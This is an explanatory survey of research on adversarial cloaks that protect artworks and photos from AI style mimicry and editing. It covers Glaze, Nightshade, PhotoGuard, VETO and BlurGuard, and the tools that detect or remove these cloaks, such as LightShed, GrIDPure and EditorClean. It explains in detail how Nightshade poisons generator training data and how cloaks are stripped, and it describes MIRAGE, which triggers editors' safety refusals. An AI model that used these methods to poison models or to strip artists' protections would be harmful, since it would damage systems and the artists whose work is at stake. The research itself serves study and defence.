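Averages like these can hide large differences between artworks. Kang and colleagues cloaked 300 artworks with each of six methods at nine strengths, then fine-tuned a generator on each one. Protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on the same artwork. An artwork that was hard to protect with one method was usually hard to protect with the others.

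An artwork counted as protected if about half the forged images had lost its style or were too distorted to use, a threshold set by five raters. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at a perturbation strength of 18/255 protected 54% of artworks by one measure of style similarity and 47% by another. That is much better than PDM's result, perhaps because the perturbation was 50% stronger and the forger had one artwork to train on instead of four.

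Hönig and colleagues had complained that artists have no way to check how vulnerable their work is. Kang and colleagues built PATINA to provide one. It makes a short trial cloak, measures how fixed models respond to it, and predicts how well each method and strength would protect that artwork, using about 28% of the computation of one fine-tuning run. For noisy upscaling, it predicted that no method or strength would adequately protect 48% of the artworks. A third of those passed the protection threshold anyway, and 26% of the rest failed it. An artist could still use such a prediction to decide whether to post a picture.

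### Whether cloaks deter forgers

Glaze's makers say on their website that a future algorithm may defeat the cloak and leave older pictures exposed, and that they aim to help artists until law and regulation catch up. They keep the code private to make targeted attacks harder. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, they compare Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though someone will eventually get past them. They expect artists to update the program and cloak their pictures again when that happens.

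Cloaks have turned out to take little effort to remove. GrIDPure takes about 2 minutes per picture on one data-centre GPU, while Zhao, Duan and colleagues report that Glaze takes about 10 minutes. At those speeds, the 18 pictures that Hönig and colleagues used per artist would take the forger about 36 minutes and the artist about three hours. Noisy upscaling needs only a public upscaler and no knowledge of the cloak or of Glaze's code. PDM cuts the artist's time to seconds but doesn't make the forger's job harder. Cloaking also reduces picture quality, especially on flat colours, where Glaze's changes are easiest to see.

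A cloak can still deter someone who doesn't clean the pictures. Even without cleaning, forgeries made from Glazed art with Hönig and colleagues' ordinary script won 30% of comparisons with forgeries from unprotected art, where 50% would mean no protection. A cloak's value as a deterrent depends heavily on how many forgers clean the pictures, which none of these studies measured.

The comparison with virus scanners has a weakness, because a new version of a cloak doesn't protect pictures already online with an older one. Hönig and colleagues point this out, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did for face cloaks. Styles may change faster than faces, so old pictures could become less useful to a forger. But if a single artwork is enough for mimicry, a forger may need only one old picture with a broken cloak.

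Hönig and colleagues also worry that cloaks encourage people to post more than they otherwise would. The Glaze team replies that most artists know protection is a continuing struggle. Neither side has data on what artists would do without the tools.

A cloak might also matter legally, even if it is easy to remove. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. Shan, Wu and colleagues suggest that using Glaze probably counts both as such a measure and as an explicit refusal to let others train on the art. They say it is an open question how the law applies to tools that remove the cloak.

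## Nightshade and the detection of hidden perturbations

Glaze works only when most of the pictures in the training set carry it, as they can when a forger fine-tunes on 18 paintings. A company building a generator trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, so a few Glazed ones make no difference. In 2023 the Chicago group behind Glaze built a second tool, Nightshade, for use against such companies. Its users want the generator to go wrong for everyone, so that scraping pictures without permission becomes risky. Here the company does most of the preprocessing, and unlike the forger, it has enough pictures to discard every one that looks suspicious.

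### Pictures of dogs that teach a model to draw cats

An image generator learns what "dog" means from pictures with "dog" in the caption. The crudest way to interfere is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that 1,000 such pairs were enough to make three popular generators draw the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But a filter that scores how well a caption matches its picture caught 89% of these pairs, while also flagging 10% of ordinary ones.

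Nightshade keeps the caption truthful and moves the mismatch into the latent. The software starts with real photos of dogs whose captions are mainly about dogs. It then has a public generator draw "a photo of a cat" many times, and pairs each dog photo with one of these cats, called the anchor. Finally it perturbs the dog photo until the generator's encoder produces nearly the same features for it as for the anchor:

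$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)-p,\;0\big)$$

$F$ is the encoder, $x$ the dog photo, $x^a$ the anchor, and $p$ the limit on visible change, set to 0.07 as in Glaze. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the generator, which trains on latents, gets that caption with a latent close to a cat's.

The optimisation is nearly the same as Glaze's, but the choice of target makes the pictures much more potent. Ordinary dog photos differ in breed, pose and background, so they pull the model's weights in different directions and partly cancel out. Nightshade's anchors are all typical of the generator's cat images, so they pull the weights the same way. When Shan and colleagues tried Glaze's method for this purpose, they needed about 800 pictures per concept, only slightly fewer than with the mislabelled cats.

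Nightshade needed about 100 poisoned pictures to corrupt one concept. With 50 pictures, 70 to 80% of requests for that concept produced an image of something else, and with 200 pictures, more than 84% did. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time. After 100 pictures aimed at one concept, the failure rate was 85% for that concept, 76% for the concepts closest to it and 5% for distant ones, so asking for a "puppy" doesn't get around a poisoned "dog". A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

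### How far the count of 100 goes

The figure of 100 poisoned pictures comes from experiments in which Shan and colleagues updated generators from 2022 and 2023, such as Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pictures. People often quote it without these conditions. Shan and colleagues also trained a smaller model from scratch on one million pictures. In that model, the number of poisoned pictures needed to corrupt a concept rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of it.

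In LAION-Aesthetic, a public training set of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of captions, or 600,000, mention dogs, and 2% of those is 12,000. If the 2% ratio holds at that scale, someone poisoning a large training run from scratch needs thousands of pictures of a common subject. Poisoning a rare subject takes far fewer, and most subjects are rare. More than 92% of the nouns in LAION-Aesthetic appear in under 0.04% of captions.

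A similar caution applies to the most dramatic result. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each damaged Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of everything, raising FID (lower is better) from 15.0 to 39.6. But that took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be one in five training pictures if the update also used the usual 100,000 clean ones.

Shan and colleagues tested several ways a developer might filter out the pictures, using 300 poisoned pictures per concept. Dropping pictures with unusually high training error caught 47% of them, with a false positive rate of 10%. The caption-matching filter that had worked on mislabelled cats also caught 47%. Each filter left about 159 poisoned pictures, and 50 are enough to do serious damage. Automatically recaptioning every picture lowered Nightshade's success by less than 6%, because the captioning model still identified the pictures as dogs.

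### LightShed

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from Nightshade itself, unlike the earlier filters, which were all general-purpose. A developer can run it in four stages.

1. Run the public tool on ordinary pictures to get as many poisoned examples as needed.
2. Train an autoencoder on them to ignore what a picture shows and output only the perturbation. For a clean picture, the output should be nearly blank.
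3. Measure how much pattern the output contains, and flag the picture if the amount exceeds a threshold.
4. Subtract the output from the flagged picture to recover something close to the original.

The third stage measures the Shannon entropy of the output, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the output that has value $i$. A blank output has an entropy of 0, and by default LightShed flags a picture when the entropy is above about 0.07. An output that is 99% blank, with a single other value in the remaining 1%, has an entropy of 0.08, so LightShed would flag the picture.

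Foerster and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100% on Nightshade, meaning the detector missed two poisoned pictures in 10,000 and raised no false alarms in the test. At that rate, someone using Nightshade would have to post about 250,000 poisoned pictures for 50 to go undetected. The method also worked against Glaze, and one trained model could recognise the output of several tools.

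Ordinary image-editing models beat LightShed by a clear margin at removing the Mist cloak in a user study reported in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the models a protected picture and a prompt such as "Denoise this image".

### A public tool supplies its own training data

A cloaking program has to be public to be useful to artists. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times. Anyone who can run such a program can make labelled examples without its code, so keeping Glaze's code private doesn't prevent this. Computing one Nightshade picture took 94 seconds on the graphics card that Shan and colleagues used, so a thousand examples would take about 26 hours.

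Nightshade picks its captions at random from the 5,000 most typical ones, so that a developer can't reproduce the exact pictures someone else has posted. But a detector can rely on the features that the method produces in all of the tool's output, so it doesn't need those exact pictures.

A new version of a protection tool helps only until someone trains a remover on its output. *GLEAN* (2024) describes such a remover for Glaze 2.1, the release meant to resist noisy upscaling.

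Examples of protected pictures matter less for removing a perturbation than for detecting one. Pleimling and colleagues tested this on UnGANable, a cloak that stops one kind of face-editing model from reproducing a person's face. After cleaning with Stable Diffusion XL, the edited face matched the right person in 64% of cases. Training the cleaner on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures raised this to 70%, but Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, reached 78% without this training. A developer who only wants clean pictures can therefore wait for a better general model, but identifying which pictures were cloaked still requires learning what the cloak looks like.

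### What the detector responds to

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (December 2025) ran LightShed with its original settings to study what triggers detection. The paper reports detection rates of 93.8% for Nightshade, 50.0% for Glaze and 100% for Nightshade followed by Glaze.

The paper presents these as rates for protected images, but its table seems to count 288 test pictures, made by laying six kinds of noise over one clean picture through six masks at eight strengths. That gives 48 pictures per kind of noise, and 93.8% is 45 out of 48. The Glaze and Nightshade "noise" was probably the tools' perturbation, often much fainter than in a real cloaked picture. That would explain why the Nightshade figure is below Foerster and colleagues' 99.98%, and it means 50% is a poor estimate of how often LightShed detects real Glazed art.

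The kinds of noise can still be compared, because all of them went through the same masks. Applying Glaze after Nightshade made the pattern easier to detect instead of disguising it. The average entropy of LightShed's output was 0.91 for Glaze, 1.27 for Nightshade and 2.46 for the two together. The paper argues that whichever tool comes last determines how the detector represents the picture. That doesn't fit the detection rates very well, since the combination would then be detected at the same rate as Glaze alone, 50%. A simpler explanation is that two perturbations add up to more signal, and the paper's frequency analysis did find more added energy with both tools.

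That analysis also suggests why an autoencoder can learn the patterns. The perturbations' energy lies along the same directions as the picture's own edges and shading, which helps to hide them from people but gives them a regular structure.

LightShed flagged 77.1% of the pictures that carried ordinary Gaussian noise, which no cloaking tool had made. Foerster and colleagues' 100% true negative rate may therefore not hold for grainy scans or photos taken in poor light. Enlarging the same noise four times, which makes it coarser, reduced the detection rate to zero. Someone hiding a signal could try coarse patterns for this reason, though nobody in this experiment checked whether a coarse pattern would still mislead a generator.

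### Detectors for hidden messages

Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, has depended on known hiding tools for much longer. Researchers take a large set of clean pictures, hide messages of a chosen length in copies with a known program, and train a classifier to tell the originals from the altered copies. Older classifiers used statistics that experts designed to expose disturbed pixels, while newer ones are neural networks that learn their own.

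Small payloads are hard to detect because, by the square root law, the evidence falls with the square of the number of changes. A message a fifth as long leaves only about a twenty-fifth of the evidence. Nightshade can't avoid detection by making its perturbation very small, because the perturbation has to be fairly strong to make a dog look like a cat to an encoder. That strength makes it easier for LightShed to detect.

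The second weakness is unfamiliar material. The detector learns what an ordinary file looks like from the clean pictures in its training set, and a photo from another camera, or from a website that compresses differently, may not match them. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) lists unknown hiding methods, unknown payloads and routine processing as the practical gaps in current detectors. An unknown method can make a detector fail, as in the *Stego Battlefield* tests. The newest methods generate the picture from the secret message, so there is no clean original for comparison.

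### Scanning a billion images

A very accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer scans a billion pictures, of which one in 10,000 carries a cloak. That makes 100,000 cloaked pictures and 999.9 million clean ones. A detector that catches 99.98% of the cloaks would find 99,980 of them.

| False positive rate | Cloaked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
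|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,980 | 9,999,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99,980 | 99,990 | 50% |

At a 1% false positive rate, 99 of every 100 flagged pictures are clean, and at 0.01%, half are. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run about 30,000 clean pictures through it without a false alarm. Those pictures would also have to resemble the ones the developer scrapes, and the Gaussian noise result shows how much that matters.

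The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with flagged pictures. A developer who drops them all at the 1% rate loses about ten million pictures, or 1% of the data, which is a small loss in exchange for a nearly clean training set. At the 10% rate that Shan and colleagues allowed their filters, the loss is about 100 million. They argue that unusual pictures help a generator with unusual requests, and false alarms may well be concentrated among those pictures.

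A wrong flag does more harm if the developer subtracts LightShed's output from the picture, because this introduces a pattern that wasn't there before. A count of flags would also be useless for estimating how many artists use cloaks.

The developer can make a larger share of the flags correct by scanning sites where cloaks are common. On a portfolio site where one picture in ten is cloaked, about 92% of the flags would be correct at the same 1% false positive rate.

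### Cleaning every file

Sanitization avoids the base-rate problem by cleaning every file. In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder only on clean pictures, without examples of any hiding method. In their main experiment, it compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 128 numbers and rebuilt them. This removes a faint hidden picture because the encoder has learned to use the 128 numbers to represent the digit. Cleaning made the secrets unrecoverable for all three hiding methods tested, two of which used neural networks. Adding noise alone did not remove the secrets.

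The same team tried SUDS on a classifier trained on poisoned data and reports that cleaning the inputs raised the classifier's resistance to attack by 1375%, to nearly 15 times its original level. If resistance is the percentage of attacks that fail, it started below 7%.

SUDS blurs anything more complicated than digits, even the tiny colour photos of CIFAR-10. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) replaces its autoencoder with a public diffusion model. The new method, DM-SUDS, adds noise and then removes it in one step. The noise has a typical size of about 90 levels out of 255, compared with 41 for DiffPure at $t^*=0.1$. DM-SUDS cleaned 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for each of the three hiding methods, with half the pixel error of SUDS.

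A picture counted as clean only if its correlation with the original was at least 0.95 and the correlation between what remained of the secret and the real secret was at most 0.30. The first condition is fairly lenient, since a slightly blurred copy can meet it. An artist or a trainer who cares about brushwork would want a stricter threshold.

Frants and Agaian built a sanitizer for mail filters and similar gateways. It targets messages that a diffusion model hides in a picture while generating it. The sanitizer adds noise once, adds a small perturbation optimised to confuse a diffusion model, and then denoises once. The receiver has to run the generation process backwards to read the message, and even a small change at the right point disrupts that. The sanitizer almost always prevented decoding of messages hidden with Pulsar, a leading method of this kind, and left the pictures looking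 nearly unchanged.

These successes were against hidden messages, which a receiver has to read almost exactly. A cloak only needs to push a model in roughly the right direction, so a treatment that destroys messages may leave part of a cloak's effect. Some cloaks kept part of their effect after JPEG compression and resizing.

Computing time is the other limit. GrIDPure takes 2 minutes per picture, so cleaning a billion pictures would take about 3,800 years on one graphics card. A purifier that takes one second per picture would need 32 years, or 12 days on a thousand cards, which a large developer could manage. Detection can reduce the number of pictures to clean, even when most of its flags are wrong. At the 1% false positive rate, about 10.1 million pictures are flagged, and GrIDPure could clean them all in 38 years on one card. Clean pictures flagged by mistake would lose a little detail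 but stay in the training set.

### When being filtered out suits the hider

Shan and colleagues wrote that even if a developer could spot every Nightshade picture, the tool would still act as a "do-not-train" filter, because the developer would leave those pictures out. That would satisfy an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set. Artists can already ask to be left out through opt-out lists and instructions to web crawlers, but developers are free to ignore these requests, and nobody outside the company can check whether they comply. Protecting the model gives developers a more dependable reason to leave out poisoned pictures.

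Shan and colleagues also present Nightshade as a way to push developers towards paying for licences. This works only if using the pictures is risky or leaving them out is a significant loss. A detector as good as LightShed leaves little risk, and a developer who drops one picture in 10,000 loses little, so Nightshade would not make scraping expensive.

Developers can also restore flagged images instead of dropping them. According to a University of Cambridge statement, LightShed's last stage returns an image to its unprotected form, and Foerster warns in the statement that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training. If the subtraction works well, the artist's work ends up in the training set. A developer with a billion photos will probably not bother to restore a few thousand ordinary ones, but might do so for a well-known illustrator whose style customers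 request. A forger who wants one artist's style has no reason to drop the flagged pictures, because they are the whole training set.

As long as developers drop the pictures they flag, any pattern that sets off the detector can keep a picture out of training, even if the pattern would have no effect on a generator. LightShed's response to plain Gaussian noise suggests that such patterns are easy to make, and a pattern much fainter than Nightshade's might be enough. This works only while dropping a picture uses fewer of the developer's resources than cleaning it.

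## Cloaks against AI image editing

Imitating an artist's style usually requires fine-tuning a model first, but editing a photograph takes only the photograph and a sentence of instruction, because current editors can take a person from one picture and put them in a new scene. This makes a portrait simpler to protect, since the cloak only has to make the editor fail on that one file. But if another photo of the person is online without a cloak, a stranger can make the same fake from that.

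In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) present PhotoGuard, a tool meant to restore some of the difficulty of faking photos now that image generators have removed the need for skill. They accept that nobody can prevent faked photos altogether, since people made them with Photoshop long before generators existed.

### PhotoGuard

The simpler of PhotoGuard's two versions attacks the encoder:

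$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the editor's encoder, $x$ the photo and $z_{\text{targ}}$ the latent of a plain grey picture. The editor no longer has a usable latent of the photo, but it still receives the instruction. Salman and colleagues took a photo of two men watching tennis and asked for the same two men at a wedding. The editor still produced an image of two men in wedding suits from the cloaked photo, but with visible flaws.

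The second version perturbs the photo to make the whole editor, from encoder to finished picture, return a grey image whatever the prompt. Running the gradient back through every denoising step didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so the method uses only a few of the steps.

They compared edits of cloaked photos with edits of the same photos without a cloak, using two scores that most of this field relies on. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, turns the average squared pixel error (MSE) into decibels:

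$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

At 20 decibels the typical error is about 25 levels out of 255, and each further 6 decibels halves it. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of pictures. Software runs every picture through an image classifier, records its internal features, and measures how far apart the two sets are in the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features:

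$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is 0 for identical sets of images. On 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 82.6 for random noise of the same strength as the cloak, 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the full attack. PSNR for the same three conditions was 19.2, 14.9 and 13.6, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 28, 46 and 53 levels out of 255. Harmless random noise scored high partly because FID runs high on small samples, so only the differences between scores mean much.

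### VETO and the editor's attention

Newer editors such as FLUX.2 work differently. They process the words of the instruction together with patches of the source photo and patches of the canvas, which is the picture the editor is drawing. In each layer of the network, every word and patch gives each of the others a weight, called attention, and takes in information in proportion to the weights, which add up to 1. A canvas patch that is turning into an eye puts most of its weight on the eyes in the source photo, which is how the face gets into the new picture.

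Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, describe a cloak that spoils this lookup. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L}=H(A^{c\to x})+H(A^{x\to c}),\qquad H(A^{a\to b})=\sum_{i\in a,\;j\in b}A_{ij}\log\frac{1}{A_{ij}}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, $c$ stands for the canvas and $x$ for the source photo. $H$ is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It is low when a patch looks at one or two places and high when it looks everywhere equally.

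Suppose a canvas patch gives half its attention to a source photo of 1,024 patches. If that half all goes to one patch, it contributes $0.5\times\log_2 2=0.5$ bits of entropy. If it is spread evenly, each patch gets 1/2,048 of the attention, and the contribution is $0.5\times\log_2 2048=5.5$ bits. The source photo gets the same total attention in both cases, but in the second the canvas patch receives an average of the whole photo, which is useless for drawing an eye.

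Entropy also rises when the total weight on the source photo rises, so VETO encourages the editor to attend more to the photo, but with its attention spread across the patches. An earlier cloak, DeContext, instead tries to make the editor attend less to the photo, but the remaining attention can stay on the informative patches. When Grebe and colleagues used DeContext's principle in their own method instead, the share of successful edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor.

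The photo's owner can't know what instruction a stranger will type, so VETO uses an empty one. It also needs a canvas to compute attention, but none exists until somebody makes an edit. VETO instead uses the photo's own latent with some noise mixed in, which resembles the canvas partway through an edit.

Grebe and colleagues wrote 300 editing tasks on computer-generated pictures. Half change something within the scene and half move the subject into a new one. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each edit followed the instruction and kept the subject recognisable, and people also rated the edits. On FLUX.2, 81% of edits of uncloaked pictures succeeded. A VETO cloak with a budget of only 4/255 reduced this to 3.3%. With five attempts per task, each using a different random seed, at least one attempt succeeded for 7.3% of the tasks. PhotoGuard's encoder attack needed a budget of 12/255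 to reduce the success rate to 12%.

The same cloaks worked on four models related to the one they were computed on, including a much smaller FLUX.2 editor, where the edit success rate fell from 70% to 4.3%. FIBO-Edit needed a separate cloak with a budget of 12/255, and 10% of edits still succeeded. One shared cloak at 12/255, optimised jointly on both editors, limited edit success to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit. Computing a cloak for FLUX.2 takes about 70 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

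### Robustness and visibility

All those figures are for files that nobody altered between cloaking and editing. Grebe and colleagues then processed the cloaked pictures and edited them again with FLUX.2. The table gives relative edit success, which is the success rate for cloaked pictures divided by the rate for uncloaked pictures that went through the same processing. A score of 0 means the cloak stopped every edit, and 1 means it had no effect. "EOT" marks cloaks made with expectation over transformation. The purification method is GrIDPure, which people also use to clean Glazed paintings. The last column shows how visibly the cloaked picture differs from the original.

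| Cloak | Untouched | Crop | Resize | JPEG | JPEG, then resize | Purification | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.054 |
| 4/255, EOT | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.064 |
| 8/255, EOT | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.190 |
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.382 |
| 16/255, EOT | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.420 |

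The processing was mild. The crop trimmed the picture slightly, the resize shrank it to 83% and enlarged it again, and the JPEG compression used quality 71. Any one of these steps reduced the first cloak's protection from near-perfect to almost none.

Quadrupling the maximum pixel change by itself hardly helps after JPEG compression. 87% of the edits still work, and the cloak is far easier to see. Expectation over transformation by itself also does little after JPEG, and with a maximum change of 4/255 it makes the cloak less effective on untouched files. At each step, this method averages the gradients from five versions of the picture: the original, a crop, a resized copy, a rotated copy and a compressed copy. A change that helps on only one version mostly cancels out, so the remaining pattern works on all five but has less effect for the same amount of pixel change.

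Cloaks need a larger pixel budget to survive JPEG, and the larger budget makes them more visible. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 with expectation over transformation cuts relative success after JPEG from 0.82 to 0.10 but raises LPIPS from 0.064 to 0.420. At the same budget, the averaging adds only 0.01 to 0.04 to LPIPS. *DCT-Shield* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for older cloaks, which survive JPEG better with a bigger pixel budget but look noisier. An LPIPS of 0.42 is about double that of the FLUX.2 cloak that Guo and colleagues optimised for one-megapixel photos. Owners might accept that much distortion only for pictures they were seriously worried about.

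The good scores in the bottom row also somewhat overstate the cloak's protection, because every crop, resize, rotation and compression in the test fell within the range that the software had sampled while making the cloak. The software had not sampled JPEG followed by a resize as a combination, and that test scored 0.16. It had not sampled purification at all, and more than half of the edits worked again after that step. The sampled resizes shrank pictures to between 45% and 95% of their size, while an editor shrinks a 12-megapixel phone photo to somewhere between 14% and 59%, so most of the editor's range falls outside the sampled one.

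### BlurGuard

Changing the spatial frequencies of a cloak's noise can make the cloak more robust for less visibility. In photographs, power falls off roughly as the square of the spatial frequency, and ordinary cloaks add far too much at high frequencies. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes them vulnerable to purifiers, because a purifier in effect looks for the most natural picture close to the one it receives. If the original photo is more natural than the cloaked one, a good enough purifier will recover it. A lasting cloak would therefore have to produce a picture at least as natural as the original.

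BlurGuard blurs the noise but leaves the photo itself sharp. A segmentation model first divides the picture into regions such as sky, face and grass. The software then picks a blur strength for each region so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{freq}}=\max_b\left|\log\frac{\hat P_b}{P_b}\right|$$

where $P_b$ is the power of the original picture in frequency band $b$ and $\hat P_b$ the power of the cloaked one. It fixes those strengths and optimises the noise under them, with PhotoGuard's encoder attack as the goal. Textured regions can hide fine noise, and smooth ones get only coarse noise.

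Kim and colleagues assumed a strong opponent who tries seven cleaning methods on every picture and keeps the result that weakens the cloak most. The table gives the FID between edits of cloaked and uncloaked pictures, at a budget of 16/255 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A higher FID is better for the picture's owner.

| Cloak | Before cleaning | After the worst cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
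| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| SDS | 189 | 92 | 48% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |

The last column overstates BlurGuard's advantage, because its effect before cleaning was barely half that of the others. After cleaning, it was only about 10% ahead of the next best cloak, though it changed the image less visibly (an LPIPS of 0.21, against 0.30 to 0.36). Much of the gain comes from setting the blur strength separately for each region, since the score after cleaning was 96.6 with one strength for the whole picture.

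Grebe and colleagues tried the same blurring on VETO cloaks at 16/255. After resizing, relative success fell from 0.79 to 0.03, as one would expect of coarser noise. After JPEG it fell only from 0.87 to 0.72, and after purification from 0.84 to 0.65. Expectation over transformation did better on both. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that a cloak is robust because it was designed in terms of frequencies. DCT-Shield's developers tested it against purification, but the evidence for PSFD, another such method, covers only transfer between editors.

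### Editors that clean the picture

A stranger may also use an editor that the owner never considered. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao and colleagues cloaked pictures with six tools, computing every cloak on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran 2,100 inpainting tasks on portraits, objects and animals, with the editor redrawing only a marked part of each picture. They also built two purifiers, neither trained on cloaked pictures.

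VAE-Trans changes only the editing model's encoder. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to about 2,000 ordinary pictures and trained a copy of the encoder to give each noisy picture the latent that the original encoder gives the clean one. Training took about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Someone who wants to edit a cloaked picture then swaps the new encoder into the editing model, and cleaning adds almost no time.

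EditorClean cleans a picture by editing it with an adapted version of FLUX.1-fill-dev, a 12-billion-parameter inpainting model whose design differs from Stable Diffusion's. In training, the model gets a double picture with a noisy photo on the left and learns to fill the right half with the same scene without the noise. Training adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters and takes four hours. To clean a picture, the software adds random noise to it, puts it on the left and keeps what the model generates on the right, which takes about a minute.

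The next table compares edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the cleaned pictures and on the uncloaked originals. A higher PSNR and a lower FID mean the stranger's edit is closer to the one they would have got without the cloak.

| Cloak | PSNR, not cleaned | PSNR, VAE-Trans | PSNR, EditorClean | FID, not cleaned | FID, VAE-Trans | FID, EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.88 | 17.52 | 69.9 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
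| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.38 | 18.53 | 60.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.84 | 17.87 | 71.8 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.99 | 19.14 | 42.6 | 30.6 | 22.2 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 17.66 | 19.32 | 53.5 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 17.30 | 19.35 | 78.8 | 27.9 | 21.1 |
| No cloak | – | 17.55 | 19.58 | – | 26.7 | 19.3 |

EditorClean raised PSNR by 2.8 to 5.5 decibels and cut FID by roughly half to three quarters. The bottom row shows the best that either purifier could do, because redrawing a picture changes its later edits even if it had no cloak. Compared with that row, almost no effect remained from AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, and a little remained from PhotoGuard and Mist. Those two also damage the picture most visibly, and adding more fresh noise worked better against them.

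These cloaks used a budget of 16/255, which Zhao and colleagues consider the most people would accept. At 8/255, simpler processing works against them. Plain JPEG compression beat EditorClean on DiffusionGuard (20.31 against 19.43) and came close to it on AdvPaint.

EditorClean works because it differs from the model the cloak targets. When a perturbation aimed at one image classifier doesn't transfer to another, the second classifier gives the right answer and leaves the picture unchanged. An editor unaffected by the cloak also interprets the photo correctly, but it then redraws the photo from that interpretation, replacing the cloak with ordinary fine detail. Someone can then give the new version to any editor, including the one the cloak was made for.

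Zhao and colleagues also gave pictures cloaked against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five newer editors, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Seedream. All five edited them about as well as uncloaked pictures, though the researchers gave only example pictures as evidence, with no success rates.

Part of this could be because newer editors are better. To check, the PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist cloaks were recomputed on Step1X-Edit, a recent editor built on the same kind of network as FLUX. The cloaks worked there, but EditorClean still removed most of their effect, lowering FID from 118–126 to 52–57. So the model that cleans the image doesn't have to differ in basic design from the one the cloak was computed on. VETO partly addresses the problem with a shared cloak for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, but the image owner has to name the editors in advance, and GrIDPure was the only purifier in its robustness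 tests.

### Chains of edits

People usually edit a picture more than once. Tang and Bharati put cloaked pictures through chains of four edits and tracked what they call protection survival. When all four edits changed content, or all four changed style, the first edit accounted for 63 to 93% of the total decline in survival, depending on the cloak. In chains that mixed such edits with crops and compression, the first step accounted for 44 to 52%. When the first step was a crop or compression, survival barely changed until the first content or style edit.

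One study concludes that cloaks lose most of their protection at the first edit. But it scores survival by how similar the edited picture is to the original, and a working cloak lowers that similarity because it makes the editor return a spoiled picture. The score also falls for uncloaked pictures, because edits are meant to change them. After one edit, average similarity was 0.73 for uncloaked pictures and 0.27 to 0.47 for cloaked ones. Before the edit, the two groups differed by only 0.09 to 0.13. By this comparison, the cloaks had their largest effect at the first edit, where the survival score dropped most.

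The experiment does establish that the first edit matters more than the later ones, and Zhao and colleagues' account of redrawing explains why. If the cloak fails at the first edit, every later edit starts from a redrawn picture without it. If it works, the stranger gets one spoiled output but can try again with the original file.

### Asking the model's maker for help

Cloaks have to be strong because the image's owner can't choose the decoder. The owner would be in a much better position if the company behind the editor agreed to build a decoder for the cloak. Salman and colleagues argued in 2023 that the developers of image generators, not individual users, should be responsible for this.

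*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a partial protection that doesn't require anyone's agreement. Commercial editing services refuse some requests on safety grounds, and the MIRAGE perturbation is meant to make an innocent photo trigger such a refusal. The photo's owner doesn't need access to the service's model. But as Grebe and colleagues point out, the perturbation doesn't stop a stranger who runs an editor without a safety filter.

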